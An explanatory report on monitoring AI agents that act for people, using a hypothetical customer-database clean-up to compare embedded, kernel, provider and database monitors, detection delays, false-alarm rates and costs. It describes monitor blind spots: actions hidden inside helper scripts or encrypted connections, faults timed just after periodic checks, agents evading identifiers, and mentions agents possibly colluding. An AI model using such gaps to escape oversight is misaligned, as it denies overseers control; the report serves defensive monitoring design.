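# Monitoring AI Agents That Act for People: What Can Be Seen, by Whom, and How Soon

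## Watching an agent that acts for you: who can see what, and when

A delegated agent is an AI system that pursues a task for a person or organisation by taking actions through software tools, with limited supervision. It may search files, run commands, send emails or change a database, and it usually takes many such steps before giving its final answer. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that when no person approves each step, an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. Monitoring is the attempt to notice these actions sooner, using software that checks the agent's steps, logs that people read later, and outside evaluators who examine the whole arrangement.

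A monitor can run inside the agent's own program or outside it, for instance on the network or at the company that hosts the model. A monitor closer to the agent may not give an earlier or more reliable view, because that depends on what passes through each position.

In a hypothetical case, a manager at a mail-order company tells an agent to remove duplicates from a database of 40,000 customer records. The agent treats records with the same surname, first initial and postal address as belonging to one person, and deletes 1,200 records. Of these, 900 are duplicates, but the other 300 belong to customers such as Andreas Keller, who shares a surname, first initial and address with Anna Keller.

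### How the agent works

An agent of this kind consists of a language model and an ordinary program that queries the model repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, which is a request to use a program or service, for example to run a command. The program carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final answer.

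In the example the run goes like this:

1. The model requests a list of the tables in the database, and the program fetches it.
2. The model requests fifty rows of the customer table. After reading them it writes, as part of its reasoning, that records with the same surname, initial and address belong to one person.
3. The model requests a new file: a short script that applies this rule to all 40,000 records.
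4. The model requests that the program run the script. For six minutes the script sends the database one delete statement every thirty seconds, twelve in all, each for 100 records and each with immediate effect.
5. The script prints a count of 1,200 deleted rows. The program passes this to the model, which closes with a message to the manager that it has removed 1,200 duplicates.

The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of what it read, wrote and did. The mistake first appears in it at step 2, as a sentence of reasoning, and the harm begins at step 4.

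When the history of a long run outgrows what the model can take in, the program replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its Agent SDK (a kit for building agents on its Claude models) that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the summary. For example, an instruction to ask before deleting anything could disappear.

### Who sees what

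The manager may see only the agent's final message. The number in it is correct but the word "duplicates" is wrong, and she can't tell that from the message alone. The developers decide how much more she sees. Anthropic's documentation covers programs that display only the final result, programs that display each tool call, and programs that stream the model's text as it arrives.

The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and sets its permissions, here the company's IT department. Chan and colleagues observe that deployers can in principle see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, though some choose not to collect them out of respect for users' privacy. An embedded monitor, which is monitoring software that runs inside the agent's own program, reads these inputs and outputs. It can read the faulty rule at step 2 and the script at step 3, while all 40,000 records are still in place.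 It sees much less of step 4. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that the smallest unit in a trajectory is a single action, so when an agent runs a helper script, the trajectory holds one command and none of the files the script opens or the hosts it contacts. The six minutes of deletion therefore appear as one command and one line of output. The deployer may not get the model's complete reasoning either. Codex, for example, receives a readable summary of it and an encrypted version that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

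That gives the model provider, the company whose servers run the model, a better view of the reasoning than the deployer has. Each request from Codex also carries the conversation so far, including earlier tool calls and their outputs, so by step 5 the provider has received the fifty customer rows, the script and the count. The deployer's program determines what text is sent. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that a provider observes what crosses its own interface, but cannot see the agent's tools, the machine it runs on or its effects elsewhere. Some providers also keep very little data. Bolin mentions that OpenAI does not store data for customers who have opted into "zero data retention". The provider might raise an alarm during such a customer's run, but it could not reconstruct the run a month later.

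A monitor in the operating system is a remote monitor because it works outside the agent's program, although it may run on the same computer. It records which programs start, which files they open and which hosts they contact. Bühler and colleagues call this evidence complete at the operating-system boundary because it covers the actions of scripts as well as the agent's direct actions. In the example, it would show the script starting and holding a connection to the database server for six minutes. If the connection were encrypted, the monitor would ordinarily not show the database statements sent over it. A correct clean-up script would leave almost the same trace as the faulty one. *AgentSight* (2025) states that tools that trace the agent's program miss actions by other processes, while tools that record system calls (requests from a program to the operating system) lack the context needed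 to distinguish a benign task from a malicious one.

The database owner sees the deletions themselves. According to pgEdge's documentation for pgAudit, an audit tool for PostgreSQL databases, an entry can include the time, user name, database, type of command, table and full statement. The values that a program supplies along with a statement, such as customer numbers, appear only if someone has turned on the setting that logs them. Without it, the owner of the example database would see twelve deletions from the customer table but not whose records they removed. The user name would identify the account the agent used, which employees may also use. The entry would not include the reason for the deletion.

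Here one company owns both the agent and the database, so its staff can compare the two records. Often the agent and the database belong to different organisations. According to Chocron and colleagues, a service harmed by an agent can observe its actions but cannot tell from them which provider's model or which customer's account was involved. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a similar problem for businesses that deploy agents, where several parties hold the relevant data and do not share it.

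The combined record would show that the agent deleted Andreas Keller's entry and why, but even it would not show that Andreas and Anna are two people. To find that out, someone has to look at the order history or ask the Kellers.

### Before, during and after

A pre-execution check holds an action until a person or a program allows it, and it is the only kind of observation that can prevent the loss altogether. Anthropic's kit lets developers attach such checks, called hooks, to run before any tool call. If a hook rejects the call, it does not run and the model receives the rejection instead of a result.

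Reviewers can find it hard to know what they are approving. At step 4 the pending action is a command to run a script, and a reviewer who reads only the command learns nothing about the Kellers. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses a reported case in which an agent deleted a user's home directory. It points out that a rule can require approval of the exact command but cannot work out which files the command will delete. Permissions do not solve this problem either. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives an invented scenario in which an agent, short of disk space, empties a folder of backups because it misreads the folder's name. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, but running it destroys the database's only active restore points.

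A more useful check would show the reviewer the 1,200 records, or a sample of them, before deletion. The company could also have the agent flag suspected duplicates instead of deleting them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classifies deleting a database as irreversible and flagging a database entry as reversible, and recommends stricter control over irreversible tasks. The agent could flag records unattended, and the company would hold only the deletion for review.

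Observation during the task can stop the harm partway. Suppose the database owner has a rule that no account may delete more than 250 customer records in five minutes. The script's third statement breaks it. If the database then cuts the connection, 300 records have already been deleted. If the errors are evenly spread, about 75 of those were valid, and about 225 other valid records are saved. The embedded monitor cannot do this unless it also tracks the script's own activity, because otherwise it receives nothing until the script returns its output, after all twelve statements have run. It therefore sees the mistaken plan before the database's monitor does, but sees the damage later.

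How soon a violation can be detected also depends on the kind of rule. Bühler and colleagues distinguish prohibitions from obligations. A single event is enough to show that an agent has broken a prohibition, such as a limit on deletions, but whether it has met an obligation, such as removing every duplicate, becomes clear only when the run ends. Chan and colleagues likewise expect real-time monitoring to work best for violations of clear rules. Wrongly merging two Kellers breaks no simple rule, and the limit of 250 catches it only by accident, since the same limit would also interrupt a correct clean-up.

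After-the-fact review examines logs or results once the agent has finished. The company can restore the 300 customers if it still has the previous night's backup. If the backup has expired, the logs will show what happened and perhaps help prevent a repeat, but they will not restore the records. No backup can undo a disclosure, such as the one Srikumar and Nguyen mention, in which an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that some behaviour is only recognisable as harmful long after it occurs, and late review can still catch it. Andreas Keller, for example, might ring eleven weeks later to ask why his account has vanished. The company can then investigate only if someone kept a log, which real-time monitoring does not require.

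### Two meanings of "embedded" and "remote"

Writers on AI oversight also apply these words to people. An embedded assessor is an independent evaluator with employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. A remote assessor tests a model or reviews documents from outside those systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* for embedded assessors at companies that develop the most advanced models. They usually mean evaluators on the company's premises, but they allow that someone could in theory do the same work from elsewhere with a remote employee's access.

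If the mail-order company brought in an embedded assessor, she could send a test deletion through the live monitoring system, see whether an alarm reached anyone, and ask the engineers why the monitor received nothing from inside scripts. A remote assessor might have the company's written description of that system and access to the model through its public interface. Neither assessor would have saved the Keller record, because assessors examine whether the monitoring works and do not normally watch individual runs. An embedded assessor may well spend her time examining remote monitors, such as the one at the database.

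So the case for closeness could hold for people but not for software, or the other way round. A monitor that uses the agent's own record is reliable only if that record is accurate, and Bühler and colleagues describe the record as evidence only to the extent that the agent cooperates. An assessor inside a company depends on the company for access, and the company may dislike the findings. Charnock and colleagues therefore want the assessor to keep editorial control of the published report and the company to have only a narrow right to redact it.

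### Measuring visibility

Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor sees, and it means little unless we specify what we are counting. In the example, the embedded monitor covers every tool call but none of the twelve delete statements. Coverage can also be high in one part of a company and absent in another. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR examined part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and found that it did not cover agents running outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, or any calls by subagents (agents that another agent starts).

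Detail is how much the record holds about each thing it covers. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent could send several SQL statements (commands to a database) in one tool call, so even a full list of calls would not necessarily list each operation separately. Recording more detail costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical for a bank to log every reasoning step and tool call of its agents, and recommend heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher.

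Detection delay is the time, or number of steps, between the start of a harmful action and when a monitor or person notices it. Measured from the start of the script, the delay is ninety seconds for the rule at the database, six minutes (one step) for someone who reads the script's output at once and sees the problem, and eleven weeks if everyone waits for Keller's call.

Monitors also make mistakes, and three figures describe how often. Suppose the company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks in a year, 20 of those tasks do harm, and a monitor checks all 1,000.

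| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful tasks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless tasks | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of harmful tasks that the monitor flags, is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless tasks that it flags, is 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four alarms are false, even though the monitor flags only one in twenty harmless tasks, because harmless tasks are so much more common than harmful ones.

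Precision depends on the share of tasks that are harmful, even when the monitor stays the same. If 200 of the 1,000 tasks were harmful, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give 160 correct alarms and 40 false ones, a precision of 80%. Researchers often test monitors on collections with many harmful cases, so the precision they measure will be higher than in an office where harm is rare. Recall usually describes only the cases the monitor received, so a monitor with 80% recall that covers half of all tasks will catch about 40% of the harmful ones, if those are evenly spread. Recall also doesn't measure how early an alarm comes, so an alarm after the twelfth delete statement counts the same as one at the first.

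## Theory: what delay costs and what monitoring can promise

Much of the later work on monitoring agents builds on a 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues. They asked what governments, companies and the public would need to know about agents already in use, and they used the term "visibility" for information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They considered three ways to obtain it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The paper compares possible designs but contains no measurements, and it calls for further study, not immediate adoption. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, presents the same three measures as key strategies for agents, and *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to support standards for identifiers.

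### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's outputs that shows the recipient an agent is involved. In the mail-order example, an identifier sent with each request would have let the database owner distinguish an agent's deletions from those of an employee using the same account. The least intrusive version reveals only that an agent is involved. A more informative version identifies the particular agent and carries an "agent card", which can list its goals, its permissions, the results of tests on its model and the people responsible for it. A bank could then refuse an agent that does not meet its security standards, and a regulator who hears of a scam could trace the agent to its deployer. But the card may also disclose who the user is and what she is trying to do.

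Chan and colleagues compare real-time monitoring to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete an abusive message without keeping a chat log. The simplest monitoring checks each action against a limit. Some problems exist only in the aggregate, so a more informative form combines the activity of many agents, which requires following many users at once. One agent that moves money quickly between accounts may do no harm, but a vast number doing the same could overload the system. Prices that move together may also be a sign that agents are colluding.

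Logs can hold anything from an occasional summary to every input and output. The deployer's log shows how a tool's answer affected the agent's later behaviour, while the tool provider's log shows more about the effects on the tool. Some harms can be found only if logs are kept for a long time. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens and interviews job applicants, hires some and then evaluates those it hired. A bias in its choices might become clear only much later, and perhaps only across many companies, so the logs may have to outlast the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their own activity automatically, which is an advantage over human employees.

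The more useful an agent is, the greater the privacy problem. If an agent handles someone's letters, purchases and savings, a record of what it does is nearly a record of the person, and a company that serves many such people holds that record. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use these records for unjustified surveillance. They suggest collecting detail in proportion to the risk and limiting each party's access to what it needs. For example, a researcher might receive only statistics, while an investigator would have to show a compelling need before seeing a user's name. In his summary of the paper, Chan adds that knowing an agent used a certain tool may sometimes be enough, without the inputs and outputs.

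### Agents outside the large deployers

These measures are easiest to apply when a deployer runs the agent for its users. In 2024 Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. That reason weakens as downloadable models improve. A person can run an agent on her own hardware or assemble one from several companies' systems, and a criminal might do so to avoid being monitored.

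Companies that rent out computing power could still detect very large deployments and ask the customer for proof of monitoring. Banks and other services could refuse agents without an identifier. An agent might get around this by using the website as a person would, but Chan and colleagues think many developers would choose the official interface because it is more convenient.

These remedies would give some companies a lot of power. A few firms dominate cloud computing, so Chan and colleagues think that monitoring those firms' customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If useful services accepted only agents from approved deployers, users would have to choose among those deployers even if all of them kept excessive logs or worked badly in the user's language. As safeguards, Chan and colleagues suggest certifying identifiers for free, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt does with security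 certificates for websites, or requiring identifiers only for risky services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. They concede that a voluntary scheme may not deter or reveal malicious use.

### Which tasks need real-time detection

In September 2025 the Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argued more narrowly for automated systems that monitor an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flag anomalies, and then stop the agent or call a person. Its contributors, who include staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, reason that the moment of action is the critical point to intervene because an agent's actions change things directly. They draw some of their support from safety-critical industries, where they find that failure detection can reduce harm, but that evidence applies to agents only by analogy.

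The Partnership would have the strength of monitoring depend on three properties of the task:

- Stakes are the seriousness of a failure. They are high if the agent can read personal financial data or alter critical code, and low if it schedules meetings.
- Reversibility is how easily someone can undo a failure. The Partnership classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.
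- Affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in subtler ways than one with a fixed procedure.

The clean-up of customer records calls for strong monitoring on all three counts, since the agent deletes personal data with a script it wrote itself. An agent that drafts product descriptions for the same company needs much less. Because no single control catches everything, the Partnership also recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps. This guidance helps a company decide which tasks to watch most closely, but not how fast a monitor must be or how many false alarms are acceptable. Simple arithmetic helps with both, using numbers that are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

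### How long a fault runs

The delay between the start of a fault and its end has four parts: the wait for the next check, the time the analysis takes, the time a person takes to respond, and the time needed to stop the agent. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute, a program checks its record once an hour, a person takes ten minutes to respond to an alarm, and analysis and stopping take no time. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any point in the hour, the next check comes 30 minutes later on average, so the fault runs for an average of 40 minutes, or 800 actions. A fault that begins just after a check runs for 70 minutes, or 1,400 actions.

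If T is the interval between checks, a the analysis time, h the human response time, s the stopping time and r the number of actions per minute, the average number of actions is r × (T/2 + a + h + s). Changing the interval and the response gives:

| Interval between checks | Response | Average delay | Actions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 60 minutes | Person, 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 800 |
| 30 minutes | Person, 10 minutes | 25 minutes | 500 |
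| 1 minute | Person, 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 210 |
| 1 minute | Automatic stop | 0.5 minutes | 10 |

More frequent checks help a lot at first, but once the program checks every minute, almost all the remaining delay is the time a person takes to respond. This limits the advantage of an embedded monitor. It may receive each step as soon as the agent produces it, but that saves little time if the alarm goes to an inbox that nobody opens for hours. A remote monitor that detects the same fault five minutes later and cuts the connection automatically would stop the agent sooner.

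The formula also assumes that every check detects the fault. If each check has an independent chance p of detecting it, missed checks add T × (1 − p)/p to the average delay. With hourly checks and an 80% chance of detection, this adds 15 minutes, bringing the total to 55 minutes and 1,100 actions. In practice the delay could be longer, because whatever made the first check miss the fault will probably make the next one miss it too.

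### When a single action is irreversible

An average delay is informative when every faulty action does a similar amount of damage and someone can repair it. For example, if an agent writes one date in the wrong format per action and each correction costs ten cents, a delay of 800 actions costs $80, and halving the delay halves the cost.

Now suppose that the agent's first faulty action is to email the customer list to a stranger. The loss is complete before the next action, three seconds later. Stopping the agent after four seconds instead of 40 minutes may prevent further emails, but it can't undo this loss. Only a pre-execution check on the first email could have prevented it, so customers can't judge this risk from a company's reported average delay of 40 minutes.

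The irreversible action may also come later in the run. If each faulty action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being irreversible, the probability that a fault lasting 800 actions includes at least one irreversible action is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 55%. For a fault lasting ten actions, it is about 1%. A shorter delay reduces the risk in this case, but these probabilities do not measure the size of the loss, which could be anything from a misdirected newsletter to the destruction of the only copy of the company's accounts.

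Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem when they scored 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Their separate safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one 1.0. An agent with one serious violation in 100 tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent with four minor ones. Because even a safety score can hide this difference, a company also needs to look at the worst cases individually.

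### Ten harmful actions in 100,000

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of which are harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor flags nine of the harmful actions and misses one. It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless actions, so fewer than one in a hundred of its roughly 1,009 alarms are correct. At three minutes each, the alarms take about 50 hours to review, a full day's work for six or seven people.

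Since precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in use, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) starts from the number of alarms people can review. If the company has eight hours a day for review, it can handle 160 alarms. If all ten harmful actions are among them, only 150 can be false, so the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.15%. The company then has to find out the monitor's recall at that stricter setting.

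*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) frames this choice as setting the alarm threshold t to maximise recall, R₁(t), while keeping the false-alarm rate, R₀(t), at or below a budget α. A company that can put a price on its mistakes could instead maximise b × R₁(t) − c × R₀(t) − C(t), where b is the benefit of catching harm, c the cost of false alarms and C(t) the cost of the monitor.

Some monitors have no usable setting within the false-alarm budget. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 2% of harmless runs, no threshold can bring the false-alarm rate below 2% without stopping all alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which describes a system that warns of agent failures, reports this problem in 25 of 48 monitor runs, which raised no alert on any test trajectory when thresholds were set for a 10% false-alarm rate.

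Security teams have dealt with rare events for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, traces the formal argument about low base rates in this field to Axelsson. It also cites one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to real attacks, compared with about one in 112 in the example above. This figure comes from a single operation and concerns network attacks, so it may not carry over to agents, but it does show that the example is not unusually pessimistic.

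Reviewers may also stop using the alarms. In *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), reviewers who faced thousands of alerts a day abandoned them and went back to inspecting data by intuition, guided, for instance, by the news. They could not tell a calm day from a badly adjusted system. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited and finds that sending them more actions to review can make the whole system less safe, though this result comes from a model, not from observing people.

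False alarms are more disruptive if each one halts the agent. Suppose the 100,000 actions belong to 2,000 tasks of 50 actions each. If false alarms fell independently on 1% of actions, about 40% of the tasks would contain at least one. In practice, alarms tend to cluster, so fewer tasks are affected. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a detector with a nominal alarm rate of 5% of tool calls flagged something in 59% of runs, compared with the roughly 69% expected if alarms were independent. A company therefore has to measure interruptions per task rather than derive them from the rate per action.

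*RESCUE* (2026) measures the harm from such interruptions, although for robots and not for software agents. Each alarm makes the robot stop and start again. In one test the monitor caught about 88% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 7.25%. The restarts were so disruptive that the monitor would have done more good than harm only if that rate had been about 1% or less.

### The cost of watching everything

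A company that wants to monitor every action has to pay for storage and computing. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agent itself. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic found that classifiers that check a model's outputs in real time could raise the cost of running the model by more than 20%.

Checks that hold an action also slow the agent down. At 20 actions a minute, a job of 800 actions takes 40 minutes. A one-second check before each action extends it to about 53 minutes. If a person had to spend three minutes approving each action, the approvals alone would take 40 hours, and the company would probably gain nothing by using an agent. The stored records also create a risk, because anyone who breaks into the monitoring system gets everything the agents have read.

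The most obvious way to reduce the work of monitoring is to check only a sample of actions. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where engineers log perhaps one packet in every 1,000. Sampling works well for faults that last. If a fault affects 800 actions, a random sample of one action in 1,000 has about a 55% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of one in 100 would almost certainly include several. But if ten harmful actions are scattered through the day, a sample of one in 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. A company can use sampling to estimate how often its agents break a common rule, but can't rely on it to catch a single disastrous payment.

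A company can also scale its checks to the risk, as the Partnership recommends. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 daily actions are payments, deletions or outgoing messages, and eight of the ten harmful actions are among them. If the same monitor checks only those 2,000, it raises about 27 alarms, which take less than an hour and a half to review. On average it catches seven of the ten harmful actions instead of nine. For most companies that is a good trade-off, provided they have sorted the actions correctly. The command that ran the script in the mail-order example was not itself a deletion, so a filter based on command names would have put it in the wrong group.

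The remaining saving comes from automatic first review, in which a check that uses little computing covers everything and one that uses more covers only what the first check flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this method to reduce the extra computing for its classifiers from 23% to about 1%. It may save less of the reviewers' time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined language models that audit other work, half of it correct and half flawed. Without a record of how the work was done, the models missed 1.4% of the flawed items and raised false alarms on 39% of the correct ones. With a detailed record, they missed no flawed items but raised false alarms on 60% of the correct ones.

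If these rates applied to the 1,009 alarms above, a reviewer would still have about 400 left to check without the detailed record (20 hours of work) and about 610 with it (30 hours). The actual result could be worse, because alarms that one monitor has already misclassified may be harder to classify than the items in the study. Per 1,000 items, the detailed record prevents seven misses but adds 105 false alarms, so it is worth having only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described took far fewer resources and cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points.

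### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculations treat each action as either harmful or harmless in itself, so they leave out the recruiting agent whose bias appears only across thousands of decisions, and agents that do damage only in combination. They also assume that faults begin at random times. An attacker who knows when the hourly check runs can start just after it and get the full 70 minutes instead of the average of 40.

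They also assume that every action reaches the monitor. A separate Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that software frameworks for building agents do not consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring. Harmful actions that leave no record lower the monitor's true recall, but the number of alarms does not show this.

The ten-minute response also assumes that the person who receives the alarm understands it and has the power to act. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on research tasks. They conclude that timely intervention depends on knowing what the system can do, observing its actions well enough and having meaningful control over it. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. If she first has to work out whether a deletion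 was legitimate, or find a colleague who is allowed to stop the agent, the response may take a day instead of ten minutes.

Finally, the arithmetic treats the agent's powers as fixed. Srikumar and Nguyen discuss the objection that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They reply that restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted, and that monitoring is meant to catch the rest. Restrictions can also change how much harm a delay does. If the mail-order company's database kept deleted records for 30 days, a 40-minute delay would be only an inconvenience, but the eleven weeks before Andreas Keller's call would still be too long.

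## Measurements of recording systems inside and outside the agent

A monitor can check only the actions that reach it, so its performance depends on the recording system. In the mail-order example, the decisive tool call was the request to run the clean-up script. The request passed from the model to the agent's program, then to a shell (a program that interprets typed commands), and then to the operating system. The script then contacted the database. Engineers have built recording systems for several of these layers and measured what they capture and how much they slow the agent down.

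### Tracing inside the agent's program

Many embedded monitors get their data from OpenTelemetry, an open standard with software libraries for recording what a program does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time, a status and some context. All the spans from one run share a trace identity, and parent-child links show which operation led to which, as *A^2E* (2026) explains in describing an auditing system for agents. OpenTelemetry also has conventions for AI software. Under these, according to *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), each agent run, model call and tool call becomes a span. A simplified trace of the clean-up might look like this:

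| Span | Parent | Duration | Content |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1. Agent run | None | 7 minutes | The manager's request and the final message |
| 2. Model call | 1 | 8 seconds | Fifty customer rows and the rule about surname, initial and address |
| 3. Tool call: write file | 1 | Under 1 second | The text of the script |
| 4. Tool call: run script | 1 | 6 minutes | The command and the count of 1,200 |

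Real traces are longer. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that they typically contain tens to a few hundred spans, and that one run of a database assistant contained 64.

The trace connects the deletion to the manager's request and to the purpose the model gave, if the deployer can access the model's reasoning. Spans 2 and 3 are complete before the script deletes anything. Span 4, which records the script's run, includes an end time, so a system that forwards only finished spans would report the run after the deletion.

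How much the trace contains depends on the developers. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool in which developers mark the points in their program that should produce spans. A readable preview of the model's input is optional, and so is a hash (a short code that can confirm a text but not reproduce it). *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform that sets a default sampling rate and allows at most ten levels of nested spans. *AgentTrace* (2026) proposes recording the model's deliberation as well as its actions. Google Cloud calculates its error rates and usage figures for agents from traces, so a call that the agent's program never reported would also be missing from those figures.

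Tracing a request is harder when several agents share a task. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs afterwards. The agents could avoid this by passing the trace ID with each message.

*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) found that tracing with OpenTelemetry added 0.1% to the time an agent took to answer a request. The traces averaged 4.6 megabytes per request, and the largest was about 27 megabytes. At the average size, the company with 2,000 tasks a day would collect about nine gigabytes daily.

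Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, criticises tracing tools because they collect data for later inspection and do not intervene during the run. Hooks like those in Anthropic's kit can intervene. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) measured how much time this adds to a trivial program that took 0.2 milliseconds to run. Recording the program's steps added 0.7 milliseconds, and calling one monitor added another 0.4. The monitors returned an answer without analysing anything, so a real check would take longer. But even a check a thousand times slower would add less than half a second, while a single model call typically takes several seconds.

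### The command requested and the command that runs

A tool-call span contains the command that the agent's program sent and the result it got back. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the computer had actually run that command. They resent 47,828 shell commands from 261 Windows working sessions along the same path, with a harmless program at the end that only reported what it received.

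The researchers concentrated on 11,982 commands with features that the software that relays them might misread, such as quotation marks, backslashes or very long text. Of these, 1,199 (10%) arrived changed, or about 2.5% of all commands. In one kind of change, the quotation marks disappear, so that `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. When Claude Code's Bash tool altered the backslashes in a command, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 81% of cases. The trace of such a run shows a correct command and a normal-looking result.

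These sessions came from six developers at one company, and the rate varies a lot between settings. In the Windows sessions of two outside developers, only 7 of 657 vulnerable commands changed. On Linux, none of more than 160,000 commands changed when the agent's program passed the command to the shell as an argument. The cause is the way a program starts the shell, which a company can test and repair.

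An investigator who has only the trace may blame the wrong component. Yang and colleagues gave a language model the traces of 102 failed commands, and it attributed 97 of the failures to the agent's model. Human annotators also labeled the failures, and the researchers corrected those labels where they had evidence from running the commands. In the corrected labels, 56 of the 102 failures were attributed to the path between the agent and the shell.

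### Recording in the kernel

The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every system call, including those from an agent's scripts. On Linux, administrators can use eBPF to load small programs into the kernel, which first checks that each program will finish and use memory safely. Whenever a chosen event occurs, the program copies details such as the process, the user and the file name to a monitor outside the kernel.

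*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much processor time kernel recording adds to ordinary server tasks, without agents. Recording new network connections and new processes added about 1–2%, while recording new files added 7–9%. Most of these measurements covered recording only the start of each operation. The kernel may still refuse the operation, so a record of its start shows an attempt, much as a tool-call span shows a request. Most designs need another probe to record the outcome, and adding it raised the increase for files to 10% in one design and 13% in another.

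A kernel recorder can also fall behind and lose events. Houssel and colleagues tested four systems that assemble events into a graph of causes and effects, and in most tests these lost 90% to 100% of the events. A fifth system, eAudit, which stores a plain stream of events without building the graph, lost none. It added about 6% to processor time in the network test and 12% in the file test. Kernel evidence is therefore complete, as Bühler and colleagues describe it, only if the recorder keeps up.

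Agents put less load on a recording system than these tests do, because they spend much of their time waiting for the model. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules in the kernel. With 32 rules active, the system added 1.9% to the time of recorded agent work and 6.5% to the time to compile the Linux kernel, a task without such pauses. Such a system can stop a forbidden action before it happens, so pre-execution checks are possible outside the agent's program too. No action broke a rule during the measurements, so they do not include the time it takes to stop one.

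### Why the file was deleted

If the agent deletes a file called `customers_old.csv`, the kernel's record is the same whether the manager had asked it to delete old exports or the agent had mistaken the only complete customer list for an outdated copy. The reason for the deletion is in the agent's exchange with the model, which the agent's program encrypts before sending.

*AgentSight* describes a way to read that exchange without changing the agent. An eBPF probe copies the text just before the encryption library encrypts it, and copies the reply just after the library decrypts it. The system then links each reply to events in the kernel, using three clues:

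- whether the agent's process started the process that acted
- whether the action came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds
- whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the action

Another language model reads the linked record and assesses the risk. AgentSight is a remote monitor, but it has much of the text that an embedded monitor would have. It needs a probe for the encryption library that the agent's program uses, though.

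*AgentSight* timed Claude Code on three programming jobs, running each three times with its monitor and three times without. The monitor added between 0.4% and 4.9% to the running time, averaging 2.9%. In a separate test with five runs per job, *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured between 1.7% and 4.5% for the same monitor. Differences of a few percent are hard to measure because an agent may take a different number of steps each time. In one *AgentLoupe* test, a partly disabled monitor appeared to make the job 0.1% faster.

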